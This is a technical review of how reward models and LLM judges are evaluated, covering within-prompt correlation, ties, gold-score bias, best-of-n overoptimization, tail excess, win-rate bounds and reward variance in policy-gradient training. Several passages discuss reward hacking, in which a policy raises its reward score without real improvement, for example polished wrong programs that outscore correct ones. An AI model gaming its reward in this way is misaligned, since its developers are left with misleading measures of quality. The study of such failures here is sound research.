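The gap between the pooled and within-problem correlations was smaller on 512 maths problems from PPE, each with 32 responses marked correct or incorrect. Differences between problems accounted for only 30% of the variance in correctness, so problem difficulty could inflate the pooled correlation less. The pooled correlation was 0.38, compared with 0.30 within problems, and recovery was 30%.

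Under simple assumptions, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. Suppose gold scores and judge scores are both normally distributed with the same spread, have no ties, and have a correlation of ρ. A response's expected gold score is then ρ times its judge score, measured from the average. The winner's expected gold score is therefore ρ times the highest judge score, while perfect selection would get the highest gold score, which is the same on average. Dividing one by the other leaves ρ. Five judges that Landesberg tested on 500 of the prompts came close to this rule:

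| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Pooled correlation was higher than recovery for every judge, but both put the five judges in the same order. Within-prompt correlation swapped Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. Five judges are too few to say which correlation is better for ranking judges, but within-prompt correlation better indicates how much best-of-n selection will gain.

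Within-prompt measures can still overstate a judge's ability if the candidates are too easy to tell apart. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, GPT-5's recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2% and its pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although its ability to separate the four ordinary responses had not changed. In real use, all n responses come from one policy and may be very similar. A pilot that drew all its responses from one policy had a pooled correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 2.2%, but it covered only 24 prompts.

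Landesberg argues that weak agreement within prompts would also slow reinforcement learning and DPO, since both learn from differences between responses to the same prompt. This is plausible, and in experiments by Wen and colleagues, within-prompt correlation predicted PPO results about as well as pairwise accuracy did. But Landesberg ran no training, so this study offers no direct evidence for the claim.

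### Ties and direct comparisons

GPT-5's marks tied far more often than the gold scores, which were equal on only 16.1% of pairs. Ties for the highest mark matter most in best-of-n selection, and they occurred on 99% of a sample of 500 prompts, so the choice among the tied responses was random.

Using only about 20 different scores need not do much harm by itself. In a simulation, rounding continuous scores to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. The damage is greater when a judge gives most responses the same few scores. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, found that 61% of the scores in a related public dataset judged by GPT-4.1-nano were exactly 0.85 out of 1. The judge gave both responses the same score in 12 of 14 pairs where they came from the same model with the same instructions, but in only 2 of 20 pairs where one response was deliberately unhelpful.

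Asking the judge to compare two responses directly removed most of the ties. On 7,000 pairs, GPT-5's tie rate fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery for best-of-2 selection rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. When GPT-5 had given both responses the same mark but their gold scores differed, its direct choice was right 78.5% of the time. The recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response.

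The improvement did not carry over to a strict best-of-4 test, in which the judge compared all six pairs for each prompt. Recovery fell from 26.2% with separate marks to 12.3% with comparisons for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5. Comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. These tests had only 100 and 40 prompts. In a larger analysis of 3,741 prompts, recovery instead rose from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons. A developer considering direct comparisons would need to test them at the value of n they plan to use.

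### Where gold scores come from

Both kinds of correlation depend on the gold scores, which usually come from human ratings, correctness checks or a stronger model.

Random disagreement among human raters lowers within-prompt correlation more than pooled correlation. Suppose 81% of the variance in true quality lies between prompts and 19% within them, and each rater adds independent noise with the same variance as the within-prompt part. A perfect reward model would then have a pooled correlation of 0.92 but a within-prompt correlation of 0.71. Averaging four raters per response would raise the within-prompt correlation to 0.89. Noise in the labels can therefore cause part of the gap between the two correlations.

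Raters also disagree about what counts as quality. In *Beyond Correlation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) found notably low agreement between two sets of professional ratings of the same translations, collected under different instructions. Averaging scores from more raters would not remove an error they all share. Gao and colleagues mention one such error, the tendency to choose a response that only appears to match what the rater wants.

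Correctness checks avoid most of this disagreement, but they measure less. A check on the final answer gives full credit to a lucky guess, and it cannot rank two correct solutions by how clearly they explain the problem. The within-prompt correlation is also undefined when all the responses to a prompt are correct or all are wrong, so it cannot measure how well the reward model does on the policy's easiest and hardest prompts.

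A stronger model can easily provide gold scores for any number of responses, but it may share the tested model's biases. Suppose a gold model and a reward model both score responses as quality plus length, and that quality and length are independent and have equal variance. The models' scores would have a correlation of 1 with each other but only 0.71 with quality. In overoptimization experiments, the gold model is usually much larger than the reward model. Coste and colleagues explain that this difference in size imitates the way human preferences are too complex for the reward model to capture. But a larger model can still have learned the same preference for length.

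Several studies of language-model judges suggest that shared errors are common. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten judges on 1,133 RewardBench pairs and found an average correlation of 0.206 between their errors. By the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is that correlation, the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent ones, and on preference pairs, judges from the same model family made more similar errors. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), judges tried to predict the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users. They agreed with one another three to four times more strongly than with the actual results.

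Shared bias may also affect the results of Landesberg's March study, which doesn't say who or what produced its reference ratings. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used the same kinds of responses to almost 5,000 Arena prompts, with gold scores from GPT-5. If the March study reused those scores, its results do not measure agreement with people, and GPT-5.2 may have done so well partly because it resembles GPT-5. In that case, it would also be strange for GPT-5 to have a within-prompt correlation of only 0.27 with its own earlier scores, or to recover 21.0% in the main test and 79.8% in the 40-prompt one, so the figures for GPT-5 need caution. The difference between pooled and within-prompt correlation follows from the algebra, whichever model was the judge.

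### When agreement across prompts matters

Pooled correlation is a suitable test when a developer will compare scores across prompts. Perrella and colleagues distinguish two uses of translation metrics: picking the best of several translations of one text, and filtering a dataset by discarding every translation that scores below a fixed threshold. Filtering requires a score of 0.8, for example, to mean roughly the same thing for every text. A reward model trained only on pairs of responses to the same prompt may filter poorly even if it ranks the responses to each prompt well.

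Errors on individual prompts also matter less for ranking whole systems, because random errors average out. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that in translation, BLEU's correlation with human scores was above 0.9 for whole systems but below 0.5 for single segments. When Landesberg and Narayan used GPT-4.1-nano as a judge, its raw scores put 90.9% of pairs of systems in the right order, although one of the five systems was deliberately unhelpful and so easy to place. But in Landesberg's later test against GPT-5.2's labels, the same judge recovered 2% of the possible gain from selecting individual responses.

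If every system answers the same prompts, differences in prompt difficulty cancel out, so the most direct test compares the systems' average scores. Another option is to rank systems by their results in head-to-head comparisons. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, took 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests, in each of which a person had voted between two systems' responses to the same request, and had five judges choose between the same responses. They then fitted the Bradley-Terry model to the human votes and to each judge's verdicts, which gave separate rankings of the nine systems. They measured agreement on individual votes with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

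| Judge | Agreement with individual votes (kappa) | Kendall correlation with people's ranking of systems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked the systems almost as people did, even though they agreed only weakly with people on single votes. Some of that disagreement probably comes from the voters. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the Arena team which found that when twelve judges all chose the same response, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

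Averaging does not remove a judge's consistent preference for one system's style. Han and Kim examined 23 pairs in which people clearly favoured one system. In 16 of those, GPT-6 Luna did not settle on the system people favoured, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair. A high correlation for system rankings can also depend on which systems are compared. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on search engine evaluation, warns that adding systems of widely varying quality can raise the correlation even if the judge cannot tell the best ones apart.

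## When does average accuracy miss errors among the top-scored responses?

Pairwise accuracy misses errors among the top-scored responses when the scores of those few responses are much less reliable than the rest. These responses appear in very few test pairs, but best-of-n selection with a large n returns them often. If the errors are random noise of the same size for every response, pairwise accuracy does not miss them.

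### Errors that accuracy fully describes

Suppose a reward model's score is the gold score plus noise, both are normally distributed, and the noise is independent of the gold score. Let ρ be the correlation between the reward model's scores and the gold scores for one prompt. Then

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

This follows from plotting the difference in two responses' gold scores against the difference in their noise, each divided by its standard deviation. The resulting point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The reward model gets the pair wrong when the noise favours the worse response by more than the gold score favours the better one. The points where this happens fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos(ρ). Together, the wedges cover arccos(ρ)/π of the circle, so accuracy is 1 − arccos(ρ)/π.

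The same ρ determines the result of best-of-n selection. A response's expected gold score is ρ² times its reward model score, both measured from the prompt's average. So when selection raises the reward model score, a fraction ρ² of the rise is real and the rest is noise. The recovery rate, which is the gain in gold score divided by the gain from perfect selection, is again ρ.

| Pairwise accuracy | Share of the apparent gain that is real (ρ²) | Share of the best possible gain (ρ) |
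|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 31% |
| 75% | 50% | 71% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

At 75% accuracy, the noise has the same variance as the gold score. Best-of-16 selection then raises the reward model's score by an average of 2.5 standard deviations of the gold score, but the gold score by only 1.25. A perfect reward model would raise the gold score by 1.77.

Accuracy, correlation, best-of-k accuracy and the gain from best-of-n selection all increase with ρ, so they rank reward models in the same order. A benchmark with longer lists might measure ρ more precisely, but it could not reveal anything that pairs miss. The choice between pairs and longer lists matters only when the errors are of another kind.

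Wen and colleagues used this noise model to predict how accuracy should relate to the real share of the gain. In their own best-of-n results, some combinations of gold model and reward model were far from the predicted curve. Gold score also fell in some of their experiments. They conclude from both findings that the reward models had other kinds of error too, and that accuracy alone may not be enough to predict overoptimization.

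### Why best-of-n selection depends on the top of the ranking

The quantile u of the response that best-of-n selection returns has density n·u^(n−1), which for large n is concentrated near 1. The chance that the selected response comes from the top share δ of the policy's responses, as ranked by the reward model, is 1 − (1 − δ)^n:

| n | From the top 10% | From the top 1% | From the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
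| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 34% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 81% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 47% | 6% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 64% |

Only 2% of random pairs contain a response from the top 1% by score. Suppose a reward model ranks 99% of a policy's responses perfectly but gives its highest scores to the worst 1%. It is wrong only on pairs with exactly one of those bad responses, so its accuracy is 98%. When it selects the best of n responses, its choice is better on average than 82% of the policy's responses at n = 10, 52% at n = 64 and 37% at n = 100, while a random pick is better than 50%. The formula for random noise wrongly predicts that a model with this accuracy would be almost perfect at any n.

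Gui and colleagues describe this dependence with a curve Q(u), the average gold score of responses at quantile u of the reward model's ranking. The average gold score under best-of-n selection is then

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

They credit the identity to earlier work by Khalaf and colleagues, and use it to calculate how much one more sample adds. A new sample changes the result only if it outscores the current best. The chance that the best of n samples is below quantile u and the new sample is above it is u^n(1 − u), which is largest at u = n/(n+1). The gain from the 65th sample therefore depends mostly on the slope of Q near the 98.5th percentile.

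If Q rises all the way to the top, more samples never hurt. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(n) either does the same or falls from the start, so a developer can safely stop at the first n where an extra sample no longer helps. V(n) can't have more turning points than Q, so if the best-of-n curve V(n) falls, the gold score must fall somewhere along the reward model's ranking.

### Which kinds of error make more samples harmful?

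A response can get an extremely high score because it is very good or because the reward model made a very large error. Whether Q falls at the top depends on which explanation is more likely, which depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose half of a policy's responses are correct, with a gold score of 1, and half are wrong, with a gold score of 0. A score of 6 is then an error of 5 for a correct response and 6 for a wrong one. The table gives the chance that a response with a given score is correct under three error distributions, each with a scale of 1. The tails fall off fastest for the normal (Gaussian) distribution, more slowly for the Laplace distribution, and slowest for Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

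| Score | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 73% | 66% |
| 11 | over 99.99% | 73% | 59% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | 73% | 51% |

With Gaussian errors, an error of 6 is about 245 times rarer than an error of 5, so a very high score is strong evidence that the response is correct. With Laplace errors, each extra point makes an error 2.7 times rarer, so all scores above 1 are equally weak evidence. With Student's t errors, errors of 100 and 101 are almost equally common, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality.

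Gui and colleagues proved that this pattern holds whenever gold scores are bounded and the errors are independent of them. As n grows, the gold score approaches its maximum with Gaussian errors, levels off below the maximum with Laplace errors, and falls back to that of a random pick with heavy-tailed errors such as Student's t. For the Student's t errors in the table, the gold score is highest at n = 11.

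They also simulated gold scores with a standard deviation of 1 and reward models whose correlation with them ranged from 0.5 to 0.95. With the heaviest-tailed errors and a correlation of 0.5, the gold score peaked at n = 12 and had fallen by 0.50 by n = 512. With the same errors and a correlation of 0.95, it peaked at n = 32 and had fallen by 0.30 by n = 512. A higher correlation therefore delayed the fall and made it smaller, but didn't prevent it. When the errors had 30 degrees of freedom, which made them close to Gaussian, the gold score was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall.

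Even Gaussian errors can make the gold score fall as n grows if they are larger for bad responses than for good ones, as might happen if a reward model scores garbled responses erratically. The highest scores then come mostly from the responses with the noisiest scores, and the selected response's gold score approaches the worst possible value as n increases. In one simulation of this kind, a reward model had 82.8% pairwise accuracy, yet the gold score peaked at n = 32 and had dropped by 0.6 standard deviations at n = 512. In another, where the correlation was only 0.5, the gold score peaked at n = 4, and by n = 512 selection was worse than a random pick.

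### Tail calibration on real reward models

To look for such errors in real reward models, Gui and colleagues use a statistic called tail excess:

tail excess = average gold score of the top-scored responses − average gold score of all responses.

This metric is computed within each prompt and averaged over prompts. A negative value means that the responses the reward model scores highest are worse than a random pick. Unlike preference calibration, the metric uses only the order of the reward model's scores, but it requires a gold score for every response.

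The tail excess depends on how many responses count as "top-scored". The model with 98% accuracy that gives its highest scores to the worst 1% of responses has a strongly negative tail excess for the top 1%, but a clearly positive one for the top 12.5%. A developer therefore has to match the share to the planned n, using roughly the top 1/n.

Gui and colleagues first tested four reward models on maths problems, with 256 answers to each problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the reward models were given the question and the answer in the usual format, none showed a statistically clear fall in correctness up to n = 256. Correctness clearly fell only on the harder of two problem sets, when the Tulu 3 reward model was given the answer alone. It peaked at n = 4 and was 6 points lower at n = 256. Compared with the usual format, the tail excess for the top 1% fell from +5.4 points to −3.1. The problem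 was also visible in pairwise accuracy, which fell from 74.1% to 58.1%.

The missing question was probably not the only cause of the fall in accuracy. Putting "[Question omitted]" in the question's place brought accuracy back up to 69.8%, almost its original level. The answer-only test had also moved the answer into the user's turn of the chat, and this unusual format may have made the reward model less accurate.

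The broader test used responses from PPE, with 13 reward models and five tasks, or 65 combinations. Gui and colleagues counted the top four of the 32 responses to each prompt as the tail. Tail excess was negative in only six combinations, all of them on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems:

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Pairwise accuracy | Tail excess (points) | Best n | Loss of correctness from best n to n = 32 (points) |
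|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

All six reward models had pairwise accuracy close to or below the 50% expected from guessing, so a developer would have had good reason to reject them for this task without measuring errors among their top-scored responses. For four of them, the best n was 1, which means that using the model to select among several responses always made the results worse.

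Gui and colleagues then compared tail excess and low pairwise accuracy as warnings that a lower n would help. They split the prompts for each combination in half. If tail excess was negative on one half, they chose the best n on that half and tested it on the other. A lower n clearly helped in nine of the 130 tests. Tail excess ranked those nine above the rest with an AUC of 0.98, and low pairwise accuracy with 0.97, a difference well within the margin of error. The spread of the reward model's scores, which needs no labels, did worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.36.

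Tail excess did help with choosing n. On the six failing combinations, the lower n raised correctness by 9.2 points over n = 32. A softer selection rule, which picks responses at random but favours those with higher ranks, did about as well. Averaged over all 65 combinations, the lower n raised correctness by less than one point, because most combinations had no problem to fix.

The wrong programs among the top four looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more often described what the function does. The failures also depended on which model wrote the programs. For Eurus-7B, tail excess was +13.0 points on programs by Llama-3-8B and −12.7 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. A reward model that passes this test with one policy may therefore fail it with another.

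### Same accuracy, different tails

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found much more evidence of errors among the top-scored responses. They studied problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Best-of-n selection succeeds on these problems when a correct response scores higher than every wrong one.

For normally distributed scores, the highest of m draws is roughly the mean plus √(2 log m) standard deviations. If one group of responses has a higher mean and another has a larger standard deviation, the highest score usually comes from the first group when m is small, but eventually from the second as m grows.

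Consider two reward models that each have 81% accuracy on pairs of one correct and one wrong response, with a policy that is right half the time. Model 5 gives correct and wrong responses the same spread of scores, with a standard deviation of 1 and means 1.26 apart. Model 6 separates the means more, by 2, but its scores for wrong responses have a standard deviation of 2. The table shows how often best-of-n selection returns a correct response:

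| n | Model 5 | Model 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66% | 66% |
| 4 | 78% | 73% |
| 16 | 92% | 67% |
| 64 | 96% | 50% |
| 1,024 | 99% | 9% |

The two models have to match at n = 2, because the result depends only on how often the policy is right and how often the reward model picks the correct response when exactly one of the two is correct. With four responses, they differ by five points, which might not show up on a small benchmark. With 64, Model 5 almost always picks a correct response, while Model 6 does no better than picking at random.

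Yano and colleagues give a rough formula for the n at which wrong responses catch up:

n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

For Model 6, n* is about 7, close to where its results peak. But n* is very sensitive to the spread of the wrong responses' scores. Reducing their standard deviation from 2 to 1.5 would raise pairwise accuracy only from 81% to 87%, but n* from 7 to about 3,000. At 1.25, accuracy would be 89% and n* would be in the tens of trillions. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to when results will start to fall.

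To test the theory, Yano and colleagues used a public dataset with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model, covering maths, formal proofs and competitive programming. They scored the responses with six reward models that rank highly on RewardBench 2. Correct responses had the higher mean score on 88.9% of problems. On 70.8% of all problems, correct responses had the higher mean but wrong responses had the larger variance. If scores are normally distributed, this is the condition for an eventual fall.

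They give detailed results for four of the reward models, for all problems and for those where they observed overoptimization:

| Reward model | All problems, n = 32 | All problems, n = 8,192 | Overoptimized problems, n = 32 | Overoptimized problems, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
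| Llama-3.1-8B-RM-RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

Across all problems, correctness was still rising at 8,192 samples, although drawing 256 times as many samples raised it by only 3 to 6 points. The large losses are in a subset of problems chosen because overoptimization occurred there, so they show how severe overoptimization can be but not how common it is.

Yano and colleagues also tried to detect overoptimization without labels. Their method fits two normal distributions to the scores for a problem, assumes the one with the higher mean represents the correct responses, and stops sampling once n passes the estimated n*. With a limit of 8,192 samples, it used 21 to 32% fewer samples than plain best-of-n selection and left overall correctness almost unchanged. On the overoptimized problems, it recovered only part of the loss. With Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B, for example, correctness rose from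 4.9% to 8.6%, compared with 15.7% at n = 32.

### Why do the two studies seem to disagree?

In two papers from October 2026, Gui and colleagues call failures at the top of the ranking rare, while Yano and colleagues suggest that overoptimization may be frequent in practice. Much of the difference is probably because they counted different things.

Gui and colleagues averaged over all the prompts in a task, while Yano and colleagues counted individual problems. As the table above shows, a reward model can make worse choices on some problems as n grows and still improve on average. The two studies mostly agree on averages.

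The number of samples also differs, and PPE's pools are too small to show what happens in the top 0.1% of responses. Gui and colleagues proved that no fixed pool of responses can rule out a fall at a larger n, because a defect in a small enough share of responses barely affects the results for any n up to the pool's size. Their maths experiment with 256 answers reduces the difference in sample size a little, but Yano and colleagues used 32 times as many.

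The 70.8% figure also overstates the danger. It includes problems where a fall must come eventually if scores are normally distributed, even though it may take trillions of samples. The scores often weren't normally distributed either. For example, the RAMO reward model's scores for wrong responses passed a statistical test for normality on only about 5% of the problems tested.

Larger variance in the scores of wrong responses doesn't necessarily mean more wrong responses at the top. Yano and colleagues report the ratio of the upper tail to the lower tail for each reward model's scores. For maths answers written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, wrong responses had a longer lower tail in ten of the twelve combinations of dataset and reward model. Much of their extra variance therefore came from responses with very low scores, which best-of-n never selects. For answers by Pythia-12B, a much weaker model,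 four of the six reward models gave wrong responses a longer upper tail.

Neither study found that average correctness often fell by a large amount when the reward model had good pairwise accuracy on the same task. Pairwise accuracy therefore seems to give adequate warning when n is small. A developer who plans to draw hundreds or thousands of samples should plot the best-of-n curve up to the planned n, using labelled responses from the actual policy, and look at hard problems separately.

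### What does pairwise accuracy guarantee?

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, a theory paper from March 2026, studies what accuracy can guarantee in the worst case. It measures a reward model by ε, the share of random pairs of the policy's own responses that it ranks differently from the true preference. Apart from ties, ε is one minus pairwise accuracy.

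The paper judges the selected response by its win rate, the chance that it is better than a random response from the same policy. Judged by the reward model's own scores, the win rate of best-of-n selection is n/(n+1). Selection can make any response at most n times as likely as it was under the policy, so it can make pairs on which the reward model is wrong at most n times as common. Therefore

true win rate ≥ n/(n+1) − nε.

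With 98% accuracy, best-of-6 selection has a true win rate of at least 86% − 12% = 74%. At n = 50, the bound is below zero and guarantees nothing. The win rate can in fact be low when n is large. In the earlier example, the model that gives its highest scores to the worst 1% of responses has a win rate of only 37% at n = 100.

Accuracy must be above about 92% for this bound to prove that best-of-n selection beats a random pick for some n. Typical reward models are much less accurate, and even the best one in PPE agreed with people on only 66.6% of pairs. Such models usually still improve results, because their errors aren't all among the top-scored responses, but their accuracy alone doesn't prove that they will.

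The paper's main theorem compares best-of-n selection with any target policy a developer might want to match. The shortfall in win rate has two parts. One comes from the reward model's errors and grows roughly in proportion to nε. The other comes from good responses that the starting policy rarely produces and shrinks as n grows, so the best n balances the two. If the target policy makes no response more than 20 times as likely as the starting policy does, the second part vanishes once n is somewhat above 20.

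The paper proves that best-of-n selection is close to optimal when n is chosen this way. Any method that only samples responses and looks at their scores will, in some cases, have a shortfall almost as large as best-of-n's, smaller by at most a logarithmic factor. Huang and colleagues had earlier found best-of-n selection suboptimal, but they measured the average gold score and assumed that the reward model's squared error was small. The two results don't conflict, because a few responses with extreme gold scores can change the average a lot while hardly affecting the win rate. A low pairwise error therefore doesn't guarantee a good average gold score.

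The paper also gives a way to stop the error term from growing with n. The developer draws N responses and returns a random one from the top 1/M of them, rather than the top-scored one. However large N becomes, no response is more than M times as likely to be returned as in a single draw, so the error term stays at roughly Mε. With M = 10, the reward model that prefers the worst 1% would have a win rate of about 86% for any large N. A perfect reward model would be limited to 95%, compared with nearly 100% for ordinary best-of-n selection. The developer still has to choose M, and the right value depends on how often the reward model is wrong.

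## Do larger reward margins make a better training signal?

Larger margins can speed up policy gradient training, but they help only if they separate better responses from worse ones. Their effect also depends on the algorithm, because some rescale the scores before using them.

### What each algorithm does with score size

Models 3 and 4 from the earlier example rank responses A to E in the same correct order, but Model 4's scores are 100 times larger. Best-of-n selection uses only the order, so it returns A with either model.

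PPO and RLOO use the scores themselves. They compute an "advantage" for each response, which is its score minus a baseline, and change the response's probability in proportion to that advantage. RLOO's baseline is the average score of the other responses sampled for the same prompt, while PPO's is a learned estimate of the expected score. If the policy samples responses A to E once each, A's RLOO advantage is 2.5 with Model 4 and 0.025 with Model 3.

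The KL penalty stays at the same strength when a reward model's scores shrink. Suppose the policy starts by writing all five responses equally often, and the penalty strength β is 1. The best policy under Model 4 writes A 64% of the time and has an average gold score of 0.87. The best policy under Model 3 writes A 20.4% of the time and has an average gold score of 0.505, barely above the starting 0.50. Lowering β to 0.01 would give Model 3 the same best policy as Model 4 has at β = 1. If a developer tests two reward models at the same β, the difference in results may therefore reflect how strong the penalty is relative to each model's scores as much as how the models rank responses.

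GRPO removes the difference in scale:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

| | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Response returned by best-of-5 | A | A |
| RLOO advantage of A | 0.025 | 2.5 |
| GRPO advantage of A | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Probability of A in the best policy at β = 1, without rescaling | 20.4% | 64% |

The division can also turn meaningless score differences into a training signal. Suppose that, on another prompt, all five responses are equally good and Model 4 scores them 2.02, 2.01, 2.00, 1.99 and 1.98. GRPO turns these scores into the same five advantages as before, from 1.41 down to −1.41. It then pushes the policy to favor the first response over the last as strongly as it did A over E. The advantages are all zero only if all the scores are exactly equal.

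Reward models that do similarly well in best-of-n selection can behave differently in training. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared reward models on 500 prompts, with a larger reward model supplying the gold scores. Three of them performed similarly in best-of-n selection, but PPO soon lowered the gold score when it used two of them. The comparison doesn't isolate score size, so other differences between the models may explain the result.

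### Why low reward variance slows training

Razin and colleagues proved that a policy learns slowly when a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to write. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the variance is for the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The bound applies to the gold score as well as to the reward model's own score. Its constant depends on the KL penalty, the size of the gain, the maximum response length and the policy's architecture.

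The reason is easiest to see in a policy with one adjustable number, or logit, per response. The gradient of the average reward with respect to a response's logit is

probability of the response × (its score − the average score).

When the variance is low, the second factor is close to zero for likely responses. For unlikely responses, the first factor is close to zero whatever their scores. The gradient is therefore small everywhere. Razin and colleagues also showed that the higher derivatives are small, which rules out a gradient that starts small and then grows quickly.

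Model 4's variance is 10,000 times Model 3's. If everything else in the bound were equal, the minimum training time would be about 22 times longer with Model 3 than with Model 4. The bound is only a lower limit, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast progress.

A second theorem shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the gold score more slowly than training with a very inaccurate one. The inaccurate model in the proof gives one good response a much higher score than everything else and may rank all the others wrongly. For example, a reward model that scores A to E at 4, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 has 40% pairwise accuracy. Plain gradient ascent on the raw scores would initially raise the gold score about 69 times as fast with this model as with Model 3, which has 100% accuracy.

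According to Razin and colleagues, some reward models lead to fast training and others to slow training at almost any level of accuracy, so high accuracy doesn't itself make a reward model bad for training. Accuracy still matters later in training, because less accurate reward models are usually more prone to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without improving.

The theorems describe training with exact gradients and very small steps. Most real training runs use Adam or a variant, which divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. This cancels much of the effect of multiplying every score by the same number, although the balance with the KL penalty still changes. A developer can also compensate for small margins by multiplying the scores or lowering β. Neither works well if the reward model separates responses clearly on some prompts and hardly at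 all on others, because no single setting suits both.

### How strong is the evidence for variance?

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, Pythia-2.8B, with RLOO for six epochs. A larger reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the gold scores. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses. Some pairs came from the starting policy ("on-policy") and the rest from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset ("off-policy"). They made a sixth by taking the gold reward and shrinking the differences between responses without changing their order. They normalised all the scores to a common scale before measuring variance:

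| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward with differences shrunk | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with low variance raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, training on an imperfect reward model raised the gold score more than training on the gold reward. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell. Policies trained on more accurate reward models also typically reached a given gold score with less KL divergence.

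After one epoch, variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold score across the six reward models. On-policy accuracy had a correlation of −0.28 and off-policy accuracy −0.51. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

These correlations overstate what the experiment shows about variance. Among the five trained reward models, variance and on-policy accuracy have a correlation of 0.999, so their results can't show which of the two mattered. The negative correlations for accuracy depend on the sixth model, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and slow. They note that accuracy doesn't always correlate negatively with improvement. The two perfectly accurate rewards are better evidence that variance has a separate effect, because they were slower at first than some imperfect ones. This shows that variance can matter,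 but not how often it matters among reward models that developers would consider using.

The experiment also shows why on-policy accuracy is worth measuring. The model trained only on UltraFeedback pairs was the most accurate of the five on UltraFeedback responses and the least accurate on the policy's own responses. Reward models with this combination provided a poor training signal and tended to cause reward hacking. The choice of prompts also matters. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that several variants of accuracy predicted policy gradient results much better when computed on the training prompts than on RewardBench 2, where they correlated negatively with the results.

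### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Because the variance of the rewards depends on what the policy writes, one policy may learn quickly from a reward model while another learns slowly from it. Suppose one reward model gives a high score only to correct proofs by induction, and another only to correct proofs by contradiction. A policy that sometimes writes correct induction proofs but almost never writes proofs by contradiction learns quickly from the first. It learns slowly from the second, which gives nearly all its proofs the same low score. A policy with the opposite habit learns faster from the second. Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this result for policies that start with the same average gold score.

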